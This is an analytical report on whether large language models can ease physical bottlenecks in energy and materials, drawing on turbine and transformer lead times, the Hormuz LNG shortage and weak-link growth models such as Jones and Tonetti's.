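# Can large language models relieve physical bottlenecks in energy and other material systems?

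## Physical bottlenecks and what language models do

Energy supply, metals and heavy industry depend on equipment, construction, fuel and skilled labour, and shortages of these now hold back output in many countries. Large language models (LLMs) are AI models trained mainly on text and code, and they produce text, code and instructions for other software. Energy analysts, economists and AI companies disagree about whether LLMs can do much to relieve these shortages. The answer depends on how much of the time needed to take a power station from idea to operation is spent working with information rather than making, moving and assembling things.

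In August 2024 Texas officials chose 17 finalists for low-interest loans from a $5 billion state fund. One was Perseus, a 930-megawatt (MW) gas plant that the French energy company Engie wanted to build for hours of peak demand. Engie withdrew it the following February. In a letter to the regulator, quoted by Latitude Media, the company blamed "equipment procurement constraints, among other factors" and said it would miss the December 2025 deadline for the first loan payment. *Want to build a gas plant?* (Plautz, 2025) discusses the withdrawal alongside the queue for gas turbines. Suppliers had adjusted to years of falling demand for new gas plants, so when orders returned, buyers faced waits of up to five years, which the state's low-interest loans did nothing to shorten. The queue has grown since. By July 2026 the manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts (GW) and was taking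 reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

A physical bottleneck is a limit on output that comes from equipment, materials, fuel, sites or manual labour whose supply nobody can expand quickly. A bottleneck can exist even while supply is growing. GE Vernova, for example, was already enlarging a turbine factory in South Carolina when Engie pulled out, but orders rose faster than production.

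Perseus is only a partial example of a scarce machine limiting output. Other developers left the Texas programme because they disliked its loan terms, and the energy analyst Doug Lewin told Latitude Media that plants of this kind were losing to batteries anyway. A scarce machine limits output only to the extent that nothing else can replace it, and Texas meanwhile kept adding solar power and storage at a record pace.

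### Stocks, flows and missing information

Bottlenecks can lie in stocks, which are the plants, lines and mines that exist at a given moment, or in flows, which are the fuel, ore or electricity that passes through them over a period. A plant's yearly output equals its capacity, times the 8,760 hours in a year, times its average share of full output. Perseus would have delivered about 8.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) running at full power all year, or about 0.8 TWh at a tenth of that, which is closer to how a peak-demand plant runs. Better operation can raise the share without a new turbine, while raising capacity takes hardware, and neither increases output if the gas supply stops.

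In 2026, war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, to shipments of liquefied natural gas (LNG). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI and the resources it uses, found that electricity costs rose significantly in much of Europe and Asia while American gas prices held steady. The United States produces more gas than it burns, but its LNG export plants were already running at capacity before the war. The shortage of plants limited exports, so foreign buyers could not get more American gas however much they offered.

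Helium is a smaller example of the same problem. According to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA), chip factories need helium for cooling and cleaning, no substitute works as well, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the conflict. Manufacturers relied on inventories and contracts with other suppliers. Good planning helped them share out the remaining helium but could not produce more.

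A bottleneck is a shortage of information, rather than of things, if something would be delivered sooner were the missing calculation, document or decision to arrive tomorrow, free and correct. For example, a grid operator who does not know how much current a line can safely carry in today's wind could send more power the same day if given that figure. By contrast, a perfect set of drawings for Perseus would not have changed Engie's situation.

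Many shortages involve a lack of both knowledge and physical capacity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away*, describes a lack of electricians, line workers and other tradespeople to build what data centres need. A model can help teach the knowledge these jobs require, but people still have to do the physical work on site. The turbine shortage began with a misjudgement of future demand. A better forecast in 2018 might have prevented it, but improving forecasts now cannot recover the years in which manufacturers could have expanded.

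### What models and agents produce

LLMs output only information. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. For example, it might run a simulation, read the result, change a design and rerun the simulation. Agents can therefore do a good deal of cognitive work, meaning work that produces information, such as analysis, design, code, documents and decisions.

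By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. Their record on ordinary office work is weaker. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard Epoch applies to people. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round that added those two models, in which none of the six models met the employee standard. One likely reason for the difference is that a computer can check a proof or test a program within minutes, while much of the paperwork around a power station has no such check.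 An error in that paperwork may surface only when a regulator objects or a part does not fit.

A language model affects the physical world only when people act on what it writes, when machines carry out its instructions, or when it has access to a control system, the software that opens valves and switches circuits. Harvard SEAS's *Bringing GPT to the grid* summarises a study in which engineers from universities, a Texas utility and a regional grid operator examined what earlier GPT models could do for the power grid. They judged that the models could help to detect broken equipment, forecast demand and assess wildfire risk. Le Xie, who led the work, called the technology a "co-pilot" and said it was not yet a pilot. The models lacked grid data, which utilities keep secret for security reasons. They also lacked adequate safety guardrails and tended to give a wrong answer where an engineer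 would prefer "I don't know". Newer models may well do better on the last point, but a more capable model does not change the policy of keeping grid data secret.

Much of what companies and agencies call "AI for energy" consists of specialised machine-learning models that engineers build for one kind of data or one control task, rather than language models. Spencer and Singh describe a system in Chile that forecasts wind output up to 15% more accurately than earlier methods, and building controls that predict when rooms will need heating and adjust the equipment. Such systems are usually far smaller than LLMs and use far less energy, and many of the commercial ones still rely on older machine-learning methods. Their success at forecasting and control is not evidence that an LLM agent able to read regulations and write engineering code will get a plant built sooner.

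LLMs and specialised models are not entirely separate. The transformer, the neural-network design behind LLMs, has also improved predictions of material properties. Spencer and Singh note that researchers and grid operators increasingly use LLMs to search and query large bodies of data and text. An LLM agent can also run a specialised model as a tool. In such cases, the relevant measure is what the agent added beyond what engineers would have done with the same model.

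### The two positions

Sceptics argue that agents working on data and ideas cannot by themselves remove a limit in infrastructure or commodity flows, such as a closed strait or a shortage of turbine blades. A World Economic Forum commentary (2026) on the Hormuz crisis makes the same point about AI itself, whose future "still depends on ships, substations and molecules". The best evidence for this view is probably the AI industry's own supply problems. The companies with the most capable models want electricity more urgently than almost anyone, and Spencer and Singh put the planned 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud and data-centre companies at $715 billion. Yet they are still waiting for turbines, grid connections and memory chips. If the energy system lacked cognitive work, these companies should have been the first to get them. Still, the best models are only months old and a new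 factory takes years to build, so the lack of relief to date is weaker evidence about 2031 than about 2026.

Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies a broader economic version of the argument to a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. He predicts that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses", meaning millions of highly intelligent agents working independently on projects. In a standard model that Paul Romer published in 1990, the growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by their efficiency, so adding many artificial researchers should speed up growth. Yet the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. One explanation is that ideas have become harder to find, in which case the economy needs more researchers. But the essay cites a newer study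 by Teresa Fort and co-authors, based on four decades of company data, which found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and turn them into growth about as well. Something else is slowing all firms at once, and the essay suggests the slow spread of ideas between firms, demographic change, and regulation that protects incumbents as possible causes. This weakens the case that ideas alone will raise growth, but it does not show that a shortage of materials such as steel or copper is limiting growth.

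Optimists answer that many bottlenecks that look physical actually come from slow design, slow approval, poor operation or missing knowledge. The power grid is their best current example. In the foreword to *Energy and AI*, the IEA (2025) wrote that broad use of AI could release huge amounts of transmission capacity "without building a single new line". On its overview page *Artificial intelligence*, the IEA estimates that wide adoption of existing applications in the electricity sector could release 175 GW of this capacity and save up to $110 billion a year. These are estimates of the potential of all kinds of AI, not only language models.

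Construction times also vary more than talk of hard limits suggests. In the United States, developers often cannot bring a new combined-cycle gas plant into service before 2030 or 2031, according to the energy group GridLab (2026). *Speed as Strategy* (Larson, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy and Elsewedy Electric built a 1,179 MW plant at Rabigh in Saudi Arabia in 14 months. Siemens Energy makes turbines itself, so its project is only loosely comparable to that of a developer waiting to buy them. Rabigh shows that a large plant need not take many years to build once the equipment is available, but it is not evidence that a language model could help other projects match that speed.

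Optimists also argue that AI agents could shorten the queue for turbines itself. A turbine shortage lasts as long as it takes to design, approve, equip and staff more factories, and each step includes cognitive work. If agents shortened every step a little, supply would catch up sooner. If robots later took over manual work, the number of available workers would no longer be a fixed limit either.

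As worded, both positions could be true. A sceptic who says only that agents cannot do it "by themselves" is claiming little, since nobody expects software alone to generate electricity. An optimist who says that "much" of the delay is informational has not said whether that part holds up delivery. The two sides really disagree about what share of each delay is informational and how many years pass before better information leads to new hardware.

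### A test of substantial relief

A model substantially relieves a bottleneck if more energy or material reaches users because of it, or if the same amount reaches them years earlier. Doing a task faster is not enough. Spencer and Singh report that AI at one American laboratory predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual physics calculation, and that one candidate might cut the lithium in a battery by about 70%. This work would meet the definition only once a factory is making the battery.

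Saving time on a task shortens a project only if the task is on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the project's total duration. Suppose that engineering and permits take two years and the turbine takes five. If both start on the same day, finishing the engineering and permits in one year doesn't change the opening date. If the developer can order the turbine only after the permits arrive, the project takes seven years, and the same saving cuts that to six.

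The whole system must also gain, not just one project. Kilby, a planned 2.67 GW gas plant in west Texas, is due to supply a Microsoft data centre from 2028. Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) explains that the plant's developer could promise that date because the investment firm behind it had secured about 4 GW of turbines, along with transformers and breakers, before it had a customer. Ordering early was good foresight, and an AI agent might one day recommend it. But a turbine that goes to Kilby is unavailable to other buyers. Unless early orders persuade manufacturers to expand production, the advice changes who gets electricity first without increasing the total supply.

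Energy savings count as relieving a bottleneck when they free supply that other users need. Spencer and Singh estimate that existing AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035 if adopted throughout the sectors that consume energy. That is about 3% of today's total consumption of around 450 EJ. An actual saving of that size would count, but the estimate only shows what might be possible.

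A language model could pass through five channels, and in each of them somebody or something else has to finish the job.

| Channel | What the model contributes | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Better operation | Forecasts, settings and maintenance plans for existing grids and plants | Operators or control systems act on them, and more energy gets through |
| Faster preparation | Grid studies, permit applications, engineering designs | The time saved lies on the critical path |
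| New technology | Candidate materials, new designs, substitutes for scarce parts | Laboratories confirm them and factories produce them in volume |
| New or rerouted supply | Drilling targets, alternative suppliers and routes | Mines open, or ships, pipelines and terminals have room |
| Automated physical work | Instructions for robots and other machines | The machines exist in large numbers and work reliably at an acceptable cost |

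Operating existing hardware better could bring results within months, but new mines and factories take years to build even with perfect information.

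## How a scarce input limits the value of abundant cognitive work

Growth economists have a standard way to estimate what unlimited engineering, drafting and planning would be worth to an economy still short of turbines and electricians. They treat output as the result of many tasks that producers have to complete together, assume that one group of tasks becomes free, and calculate how much total output rises. In the simplest version, the increase depends on the share of costs that went to those tasks beforehand and on how easily doing more of them can make up for a shortage of the others.

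### The production function

Suppose that building power stations takes two inputs. C is cognitive work, and R is everything else, including turbines, steel, cranes and the people who install them. Output Y, say the megawatts that builders complete in a year, is

Y = (a·C^ρ + b·R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights a and b are positive constants that set how much each input matters. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which means that if the price of R rises by 1% relative to the price of C, builders reduce the ratio of R to C by about σ%. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function because σ is the same for every mix of inputs.

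When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and output has a ceiling, however abundant cognitive work becomes. If σ = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/Y = a/C + b/R. As C grows, a/C approaches zero, so output can never exceed R/b however much design work engineers or AI agents produce. At σ = 0, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like blades and a turbine shaft. At σ = 1 or above, there is no ceiling, and enough cognitive work could yield any number of power stations from a fixed stock of steel. Few people believe this, which is the simplest reason to put σ below 1.

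The scarce tasks in such a function are its weak links. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of economic development on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The same function describes what an economy loses when its energy supply falls.

### What unlimited cognitive work would add

Let s be cognitive work's share of total cost. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, as it would in a competitive market, then s = a·(C/Y)^ρ, and the share of everything else is 1 − s = b·(R/Y)^ρ.

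Now let C become free and unlimited while R stays as it is. Because ρ is negative, C^ρ shrinks to zero, and the new output Y′ satisfies Y′^ρ = b·R^ρ. By the cost-share equation, b·R^ρ equals (1 − s)·Y^ρ. Dividing both sides by Y^ρ and taking the root gives the bound:

Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is simply 1/(1 − s).

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti derive this result for the whole American economy. Their smallest example is software, which Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts at 2% of GDP. He concludes that infinite software would leave Americans "just 2% richer", assuming σ = 0.5. The gain is below 1% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti (2026) prefer in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

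The table gives output after a group of tasks becomes free, as a multiple of output before.

| Cost share of the free tasks | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| 10% (illustrative) | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.58 |
| 33% (cognitive labour) | 1.14 | 1.50 | 3.38 | 38.4 |

Suppose, for illustration, that cognitive work makes up 10% of the cost of new power stations. Unlimited free engineering would yield about 4% more capacity from the same turbines and crews at σ = 0.25, 11% more at σ = 0.5 and 158% more at σ = 0.9. People who agree on what AI agents can do and what engineering costs could therefore still differ about fortyfold in their estimates of the agents' value because they assume different values of σ.

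When σ is below 1, most of the gain from additional cognitive work also comes early. If cognitive work has a 10% share and σ = 0.5, ten times as much of it raises output by 9.9%, and an infinite amount raises output by 11.1%. A million artificial engineers would therefore add very little to what the first few thousand had done, unless they could also ease the scarcity of R.

The bound holds R fixed, but in practice some of the people AI replaces could move to the remaining tasks. If all of them did, and were as productive there as the people already doing the work, the gain at σ = 0.5 would rise from 11% to 23%. Some retraining is plausible over a decade. An engineer can slowly become an electrician, but retraining does not increase the supply of equipment such as turbines.

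Cost shares are also a poor guide to tasks that cause delay. The formula assumes that an input's price measures what more of it would add. That works for steel, which a builder can buy by the tonne, but not for an approval that nobody can pay to speed up. A grid study might cost far less than 1% of a project and still keep a finished plant idle for a year. For such tasks, the critical path is a better guide than cost shares, and the bound could seriously understate the value of finishing them sooner.

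### Choosing σ and the range of automatable tasks

Jones and Tonetti base their value for σ on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. They cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues with a mean estimate of 0.3, and individual studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for σ because the estimates include firms' ability to shift whole tasks from people to machines, whereas σ describes substitution between tasks.

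Their other evidence is the share of American business income paid for the use of computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet this share rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%. When σ is below 1, the price of an increasingly abundant input falls proportionally faster than its quantity grows, so its share of spending falls. If σ were above 1, the share should have kept rising.

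These studies are good evidence that σ is below 1 for the economy as a whole, but much weaker evidence about energy projects, because none of them measures how well design work can replace a turbine or a transformer. Inside a gas plant, σ is probably close to zero, since design work can't replace a missing turbine. For a state's electricity supply it must be higher, because developers can build something else, as they did in Texas with solar power and batteries. Estimates of σ for energy should therefore specify whether they describe a machine, a plant or a whole grid, and how many years buyers have to adjust.

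The dispute is also about which tasks AI can take over. About two thirds of American GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely with a computer. In their calculation, making that third of the economy infinitely productive raises GDP by 18% at σ = 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives a newer example in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The bound gives that result only if σ is about 0.2, so the lower elasticity offsets the larger share of inputs that AI replaces. At σ = 0.5, replacing the same half would double output.

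Even if machines did 95% of tasks with infinite productivity, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that output would be only about 3.6 times as high at σ = 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such work include rewiring a renovated building, which is close to the labour that data-centre builders say they lack.

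### Automation since 1950 and two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti's paper, which they still label preliminary, aims mainly to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. In their model, either a person or a machine can do any task, and firms switch to the machine once it is cheaper. At the moment of switching, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes in later years, because machines improve faster than people.

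They apply this to official American data on output, labour and capital. They find that in private business from 1950 to 2023, machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Over the same period, the share of tasks that machines perform rose from about a third to about four fifths.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain, would have disappeared. Machines' share of income in 2023 would have been almost nothing, instead of the actual 42%. Automated tasks such as threshing or adding figures would have become practically free, but the tasks people still did by hand would have limited total output.

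Language models are improving quickly at coding and analysis, which computers had already made cheaper. On Jones and Tonetti's account, the gains from that kind of improvement soon reach a limit, and large gains come when machines take over tasks that people still do. In energy and heavy industry, many of those tasks are physical.

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas raise the productivity of machines and people, higher output pays for more research, and research produces more ideas. They simulate two cases:

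- AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private business sector. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend.
- Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

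A single quantity, Φ, separates gradual growth from explosion, with the line at Φ = 1. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / initial growth

where x is the automation rate, the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. They put human improvement at 0.5% a year and initial growth at 3%. At σ = 0.3, an x of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 1, and an x of 4% gives about 2. More precise values from the full model are 0.95 and 2.06. The slow case therefore sits just below the line, and a modest error in x would push it over. So the contrast between 2.5% growth and an explosion comes from how fast machines take over tasks, with σ the same in both cases.

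This is a concern because x is the least certain number in the paper. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector, and then to judge how far machines had taken over each task in successive decades. They call this measurement "heroic", and in their January version they described it as the key "weak link" in their results. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the paper's account of the past would no longer hold.

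The 87% also depends on σ, becoming 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, where productivity in the frozen economy would have fallen. The January version reported that freezing automation would have removed essentially all productivity growth, and that incomes in 2060 would be 19% above trend. By March the income figure was 13%. Changes of this size are normal in a working paper, but they are a reason not to rely on any one date or percentage. The qualitative finding, that growth depends on machines spreading to new tasks, holds in most of the checks.

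Applying the model to physical bottlenecks raises a further problem, because it contains labour and capital but no fuel, land or ore. A fifth of output is invested each year and becomes capital immediately, so a five-year queue for turbines cannot occur. The scarce input is always slowly improving human labour. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, so scarcity will persist in energy and physical goods. Adding such essential inputs would slow growth in both simulations, especially the faster one, because an economy growing at 10% a year needs new mines and power stations far sooner.

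### Essential tasks that no machine can do

Related theory considers what happens if machines can never do some physical task. It starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any human work given enough computing power. Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount of the task performed does too, or if a little more of the task becomes enormously valuable. In the model, AI eventually performs all bottleneck tasks, and labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power expands.

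Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, separates physical tasks from cognitive ones. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, tend to be hard for machines, while mathematics is often the reverse. In Bara's version the amount of a task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to the task, and α is the computing power that replaces one unit of labour. Bara assumes that α is far larger for physical tasks than for cognitive ones, and infinite for some of them.

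People could keep doing an essential physical task permanently in two cases. If the world's computing power stops growing at some maximum, they keep the task whenever replacing them would take more than that maximum. If computing power grows forever, they keep it only if no finite amount could replace them. Bara then assumes that output combines cognitive and physical work with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and shows that labour's share of income settles at the weight of physical work in the production function. If that weight is one half, for example, labour receives half of income.

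The second route depends heavily on α being infinite for physical work. Bara's own numerical example uses a finite α, ten million times larger for physical work than for cognitive work, and computing power that grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92, when labour's share drops to zero. If computing power doubled every year instead, machines would take over the physical work after about 27 years. More efficient robot software would also bring that date forward, because it lowers α.

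An infinite α is hard to defend on physical grounds. An electrician's brain and body use a finite amount of energy to rewire a building, so no known law of physics rules out a machine that does the same. Bara suggests that energy and real-time limits in robotics might make α infinite, and these limits could keep it very high for a long time. Legal requirements for a human signature, or customers who insist on a human, might come closer to a permanent barrier. Even a finite and affordable α would not mean that enough machines existed to do the job, because robots need motors, sensors and batteries as well as computing power.

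Permanent human work would not necessarily limit growth, either. With σ = 1 and a weight of one half on each kind of work, Bara's growth formula implies that output rises by about 10% a year if computing power grows at the rate in the example and the number of workers stays fixed. People would still receive half the income. Permanent human work imposes a ceiling only if σ is below 1, as Jones and Tonetti assume.

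Whether machines will eventually master every task matters less than it seems for decisions in the next few decades. A task that they will master in 2080 limits output in 2035 just as much as one they will never master. Jones and Tonetti ran their slow simulation with full automation, with 3% of tasks reserved for people forever, and with an intermediate case, and the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

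### Objections to the weak-link models

Critics mostly accept the algebra but dispute its assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has nothing specific to AI. A single stock of ideas improves every task, although firms have good reason to direct their research at their own bottlenecks. The model does not separately represent AI that improves AI. The parameters for how research turns into ideas come from decades when no machine could search the literature or propose experiments. Coey suggests adding digital workers, a kind of labour that a company can expand through investment, which would remove the main drag on growth in the model.

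The point about aiming research at bottlenecks is the strongest of these, and it has some theoretical support. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) analyses an economy in which machines get better at a task as data about it accumulate. In its model, when tasks are complements, more capital goes to the tasks with little data, and automation keeps spreading. Profit draws investment towards the bottleneck, but GE Vernova's growing backlog suggests that relief can be slow even when the incentive is strong. Digital workers can help with engineering and paperwork immediately, but they would need robotic bodies to help install a transformer.

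The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that Jones and Tonetti underestimate the pace of automation because their data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems with general abilities had much effect on the economy. Since then, tests by METR, an evaluation group, have shown a rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Bayesian Investor expects the same pattern in physical work, with robots matching a typical human at general labour by about 2030. Growth would then reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of the Jones and Tonetti model.

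This objection matters because Φ responds sharply to the automation rate. If x rises well above 4%, the model no longer predicts slow growth. However, there is much less evidence for robots by 2030 than for coding agents. METR's tests concern work on a computer, and applying their results to general manual labour is mostly extrapolation. Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. That doesn't follow, because in the production function a shortage of transformers limits output in the same way as a shortage of electricians. In the same post, Bayesian Investor expects energy limits to remain as weak links after 2030, so this optimist and the sceptics disagree less about energy than their growth forecasts suggest.

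*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal reply. It models research sectors as a network in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software or hardware speeds up further research. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity (infinite growth in finite time) within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

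The contrast with Jones and Tonetti is less sharp than the gap between six years and several decades implies, because both papers include feedback between automation and research, and both can produce an explosion despite weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, finds that Davidson and colleagues' result depends on how fast tasks are automated. A feedback loop confined to software can run on existing chips, but one that needs more chips, laboratories and power stations has to wait for them to be built at each turn. Even the software loop may be slower than a simple model implies. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the possibility that having more AI researchers work at the same time speeds up progress less than proportionally. Benjamin Jones has applied the weak-link argument to research itself.

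Finally, s and σ can move from the values economists measured, because firms can redesign production to need less of the scarce input. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, argue that AI has had limited effect so far mainly because most organisations still use it to speed up workflows designed before it existed. If they are right, today's cost shares reflect those old workflows. An AI agent that helps a utility redesign a substation to avoid using a scarce type of transformer raises σ, or reduces the weight on the scarce input in the production function, rather than only making the old design cheaper.

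This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect more from language models than the bound allows. It is also the hardest to quantify, because nobody can measure σ for a production method that firms have not yet invented. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took around 50 years to change the economy. AI could shorten the part of that time firms spend working out better production methods. They would still have to order new equipment, and a factory that redesigns around one scarce component may have to wait for another.

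## What sets the lead times of power equipment and construction

Cost shares are a poor guide to delay, so the value of faster cognitive work in energy depends on lead times. A lead time is the time from ordering equipment or starting a project to having it in service. Spencer and Singh list gas turbines, transformers, transmission lines and grid connections among the bottlenecks. The causes of delay differ enough that a tool that shortened one wait might do nothing for another.

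### Gas turbines

A large gas turbine ordered now takes more than five years to arrive and a smaller one takes 18 to 36 months, according to Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation. oEnergetice.cz's *Gas turbine manufacturers expand capacity, but lead times continue to lengthen* cites EPRI data showing that the most powerful turbines typically took up to three years to arrive two years ago. Some equipment now takes seven years.

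Buyers are ordering turbines faster than factories can make them. The IEA reports that orders surged 70% in 2025, and Noble reports a similar rise, from 58.2 GW in 2024 to 100.3 GW. Spencer and Singh put the leading manufacturers' combined capacity at 50 to 60 GW a year, while the consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts global capacity at 60 to 70 GW. If buyers kept ordering 100 GW a year and factories made 60 GW, the backlog would grow each year by 40 GW, or eight months of output.

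Dividing a manufacturer's backlog by its yearly output gives a rough check on the waits companies quote. Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW of turbines between April and June 2026 and had a backlog of 69 GW, as Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take almost three years, close to the company's own figure of three years or more. It also booked 15 GW of new orders that quarter. GE Vernova's 116 GW would take nearly six years at the 20 GW a year it planned to reach by mid-2026, and just under five at the 24 GW a year it plans for 2028, which fits its reservations for 2031.

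Noble argues that the limit is the manufacturing system rather than turbine technology. Manufacturers need more castings, factory space, assembly capacity and people. EPRI experts interviewed in Power Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030* say the scarcest parts are rotor forgings and the blades in the turbine's hot section. These blades work in gas that can be hotter than their metal's melting point. Foundries cast the most advanced ones with internal cooling channels and grow each as a single crystal of nickel alloy, because hot metal tends to fail along the boundaries between crystals. Only a handful of suppliers can do this at scale, and Wood Mackenzie, quoted by Utility Dive (2026), calls this casting work the industry's "critical bottleneck". Very few plants can forge the biggest components, which is one reason small turbines arrive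 sooner.

Adding suppliers is slow. Many of the firms that make large forgings already serve several turbine manufacturers, so a new contract may only move a forging from one customer to another. A new foundry also has to show that its blades are reliable, and faults often appear only after parts enter service. EPRI has used a resonance test to catch some of these faults earlier. Better inspection, which is information work, might make manufacturers more willing to accept new suppliers, but it's unclear how much time that would save.

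### Why manufacturers expand cautiously

The manufacturers are expanding, but mostly inside the factories they already have. Siemens Energy plans to go from 17 GW a year in 2024 to 30 GW by 2028–2030 without enlarging its factory footprint, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plans a 30% increase, according to Spencer and Singh. Spencer and Singh link this restraint to the long period of weak orders before it.

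The industry has also been through a boom and bust. Gas turbine orders in 2025 were the second-highest on record, behind only the peak of the early 2000s (Luckow 2026, *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*). Developers added more than 200 GW of power plants to American grids between 2000 and 2005, and then new demand disappeared. In 2005 ABB, a leading transformer manufacturer, closed facilities and laid off 10% of its transformer staff, and its chief executive blamed overcapacity (Horton 2026, *AI is going to run out of power*).

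Noble expects this boom to last longer, because orders now come from data centres, industry, electrification and the replacement of old plants, whereas the earlier boom depended on a single sector. The newest evidence is mixed. GE Vernova's chief executive told investors in late October that turbine orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). Two weeks later Siemens Energy reported orders at a record pace and said that elevated turbine demand could persist through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). A slowdown could mean that buyers need fewer turbines, or only that delivery in 2031 is too late for them.

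Manufacturers also profit from scarcity. Wood Mackenzie expects turbine prices to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 level. A manufacturer with a full order book can earn more on each turbine without adding capacity, and adding too much would push prices back down. A Mitsubishi Power executive says in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that the bottleneck is the capacity of the supply chain, "not the demand or the capital". That is a fair description of this year's output, but over a decade the supply chain's capacity depends on how much capital its owners decide to risk.

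A language model might improve the demand forecasts behind such decisions. But much of the uncertainty is about what AI companies, utilities and governments will choose to do, and a binding contract reduces that uncertainty more than a forecast can. Entergy, a utility that plans seven gas plants for a Meta data centre in Louisiana, told Utility Dive that it has long-term agreements with manufacturers at prices set when it joined the queue. Such agreements give manufacturers some assurance that they will still have customers when a new production line opens.

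Chipmaking shows the same pattern outside energy. In 2025 the limit on AI server production was packaging, the final stage of chipmaking, which encloses a chip and connects it to power. Then high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, ran short. Spencer and Singh report that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Bringing a new chip factory into operation takes about two years, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

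### Large transformers

Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and large power plants and data centres need them to connect to high-voltage lines. Spencer and Singh give an average wait of two to three years for a transformer, and Gallino, who teaches operations at the Wharton School, gives about two and a half. Horton, a former official in the British government's energy department, writes that high-voltage transformers have recently taken five years or more. He means units that manufacturers build to order for large networks, which probably explains why his estimate is longer.

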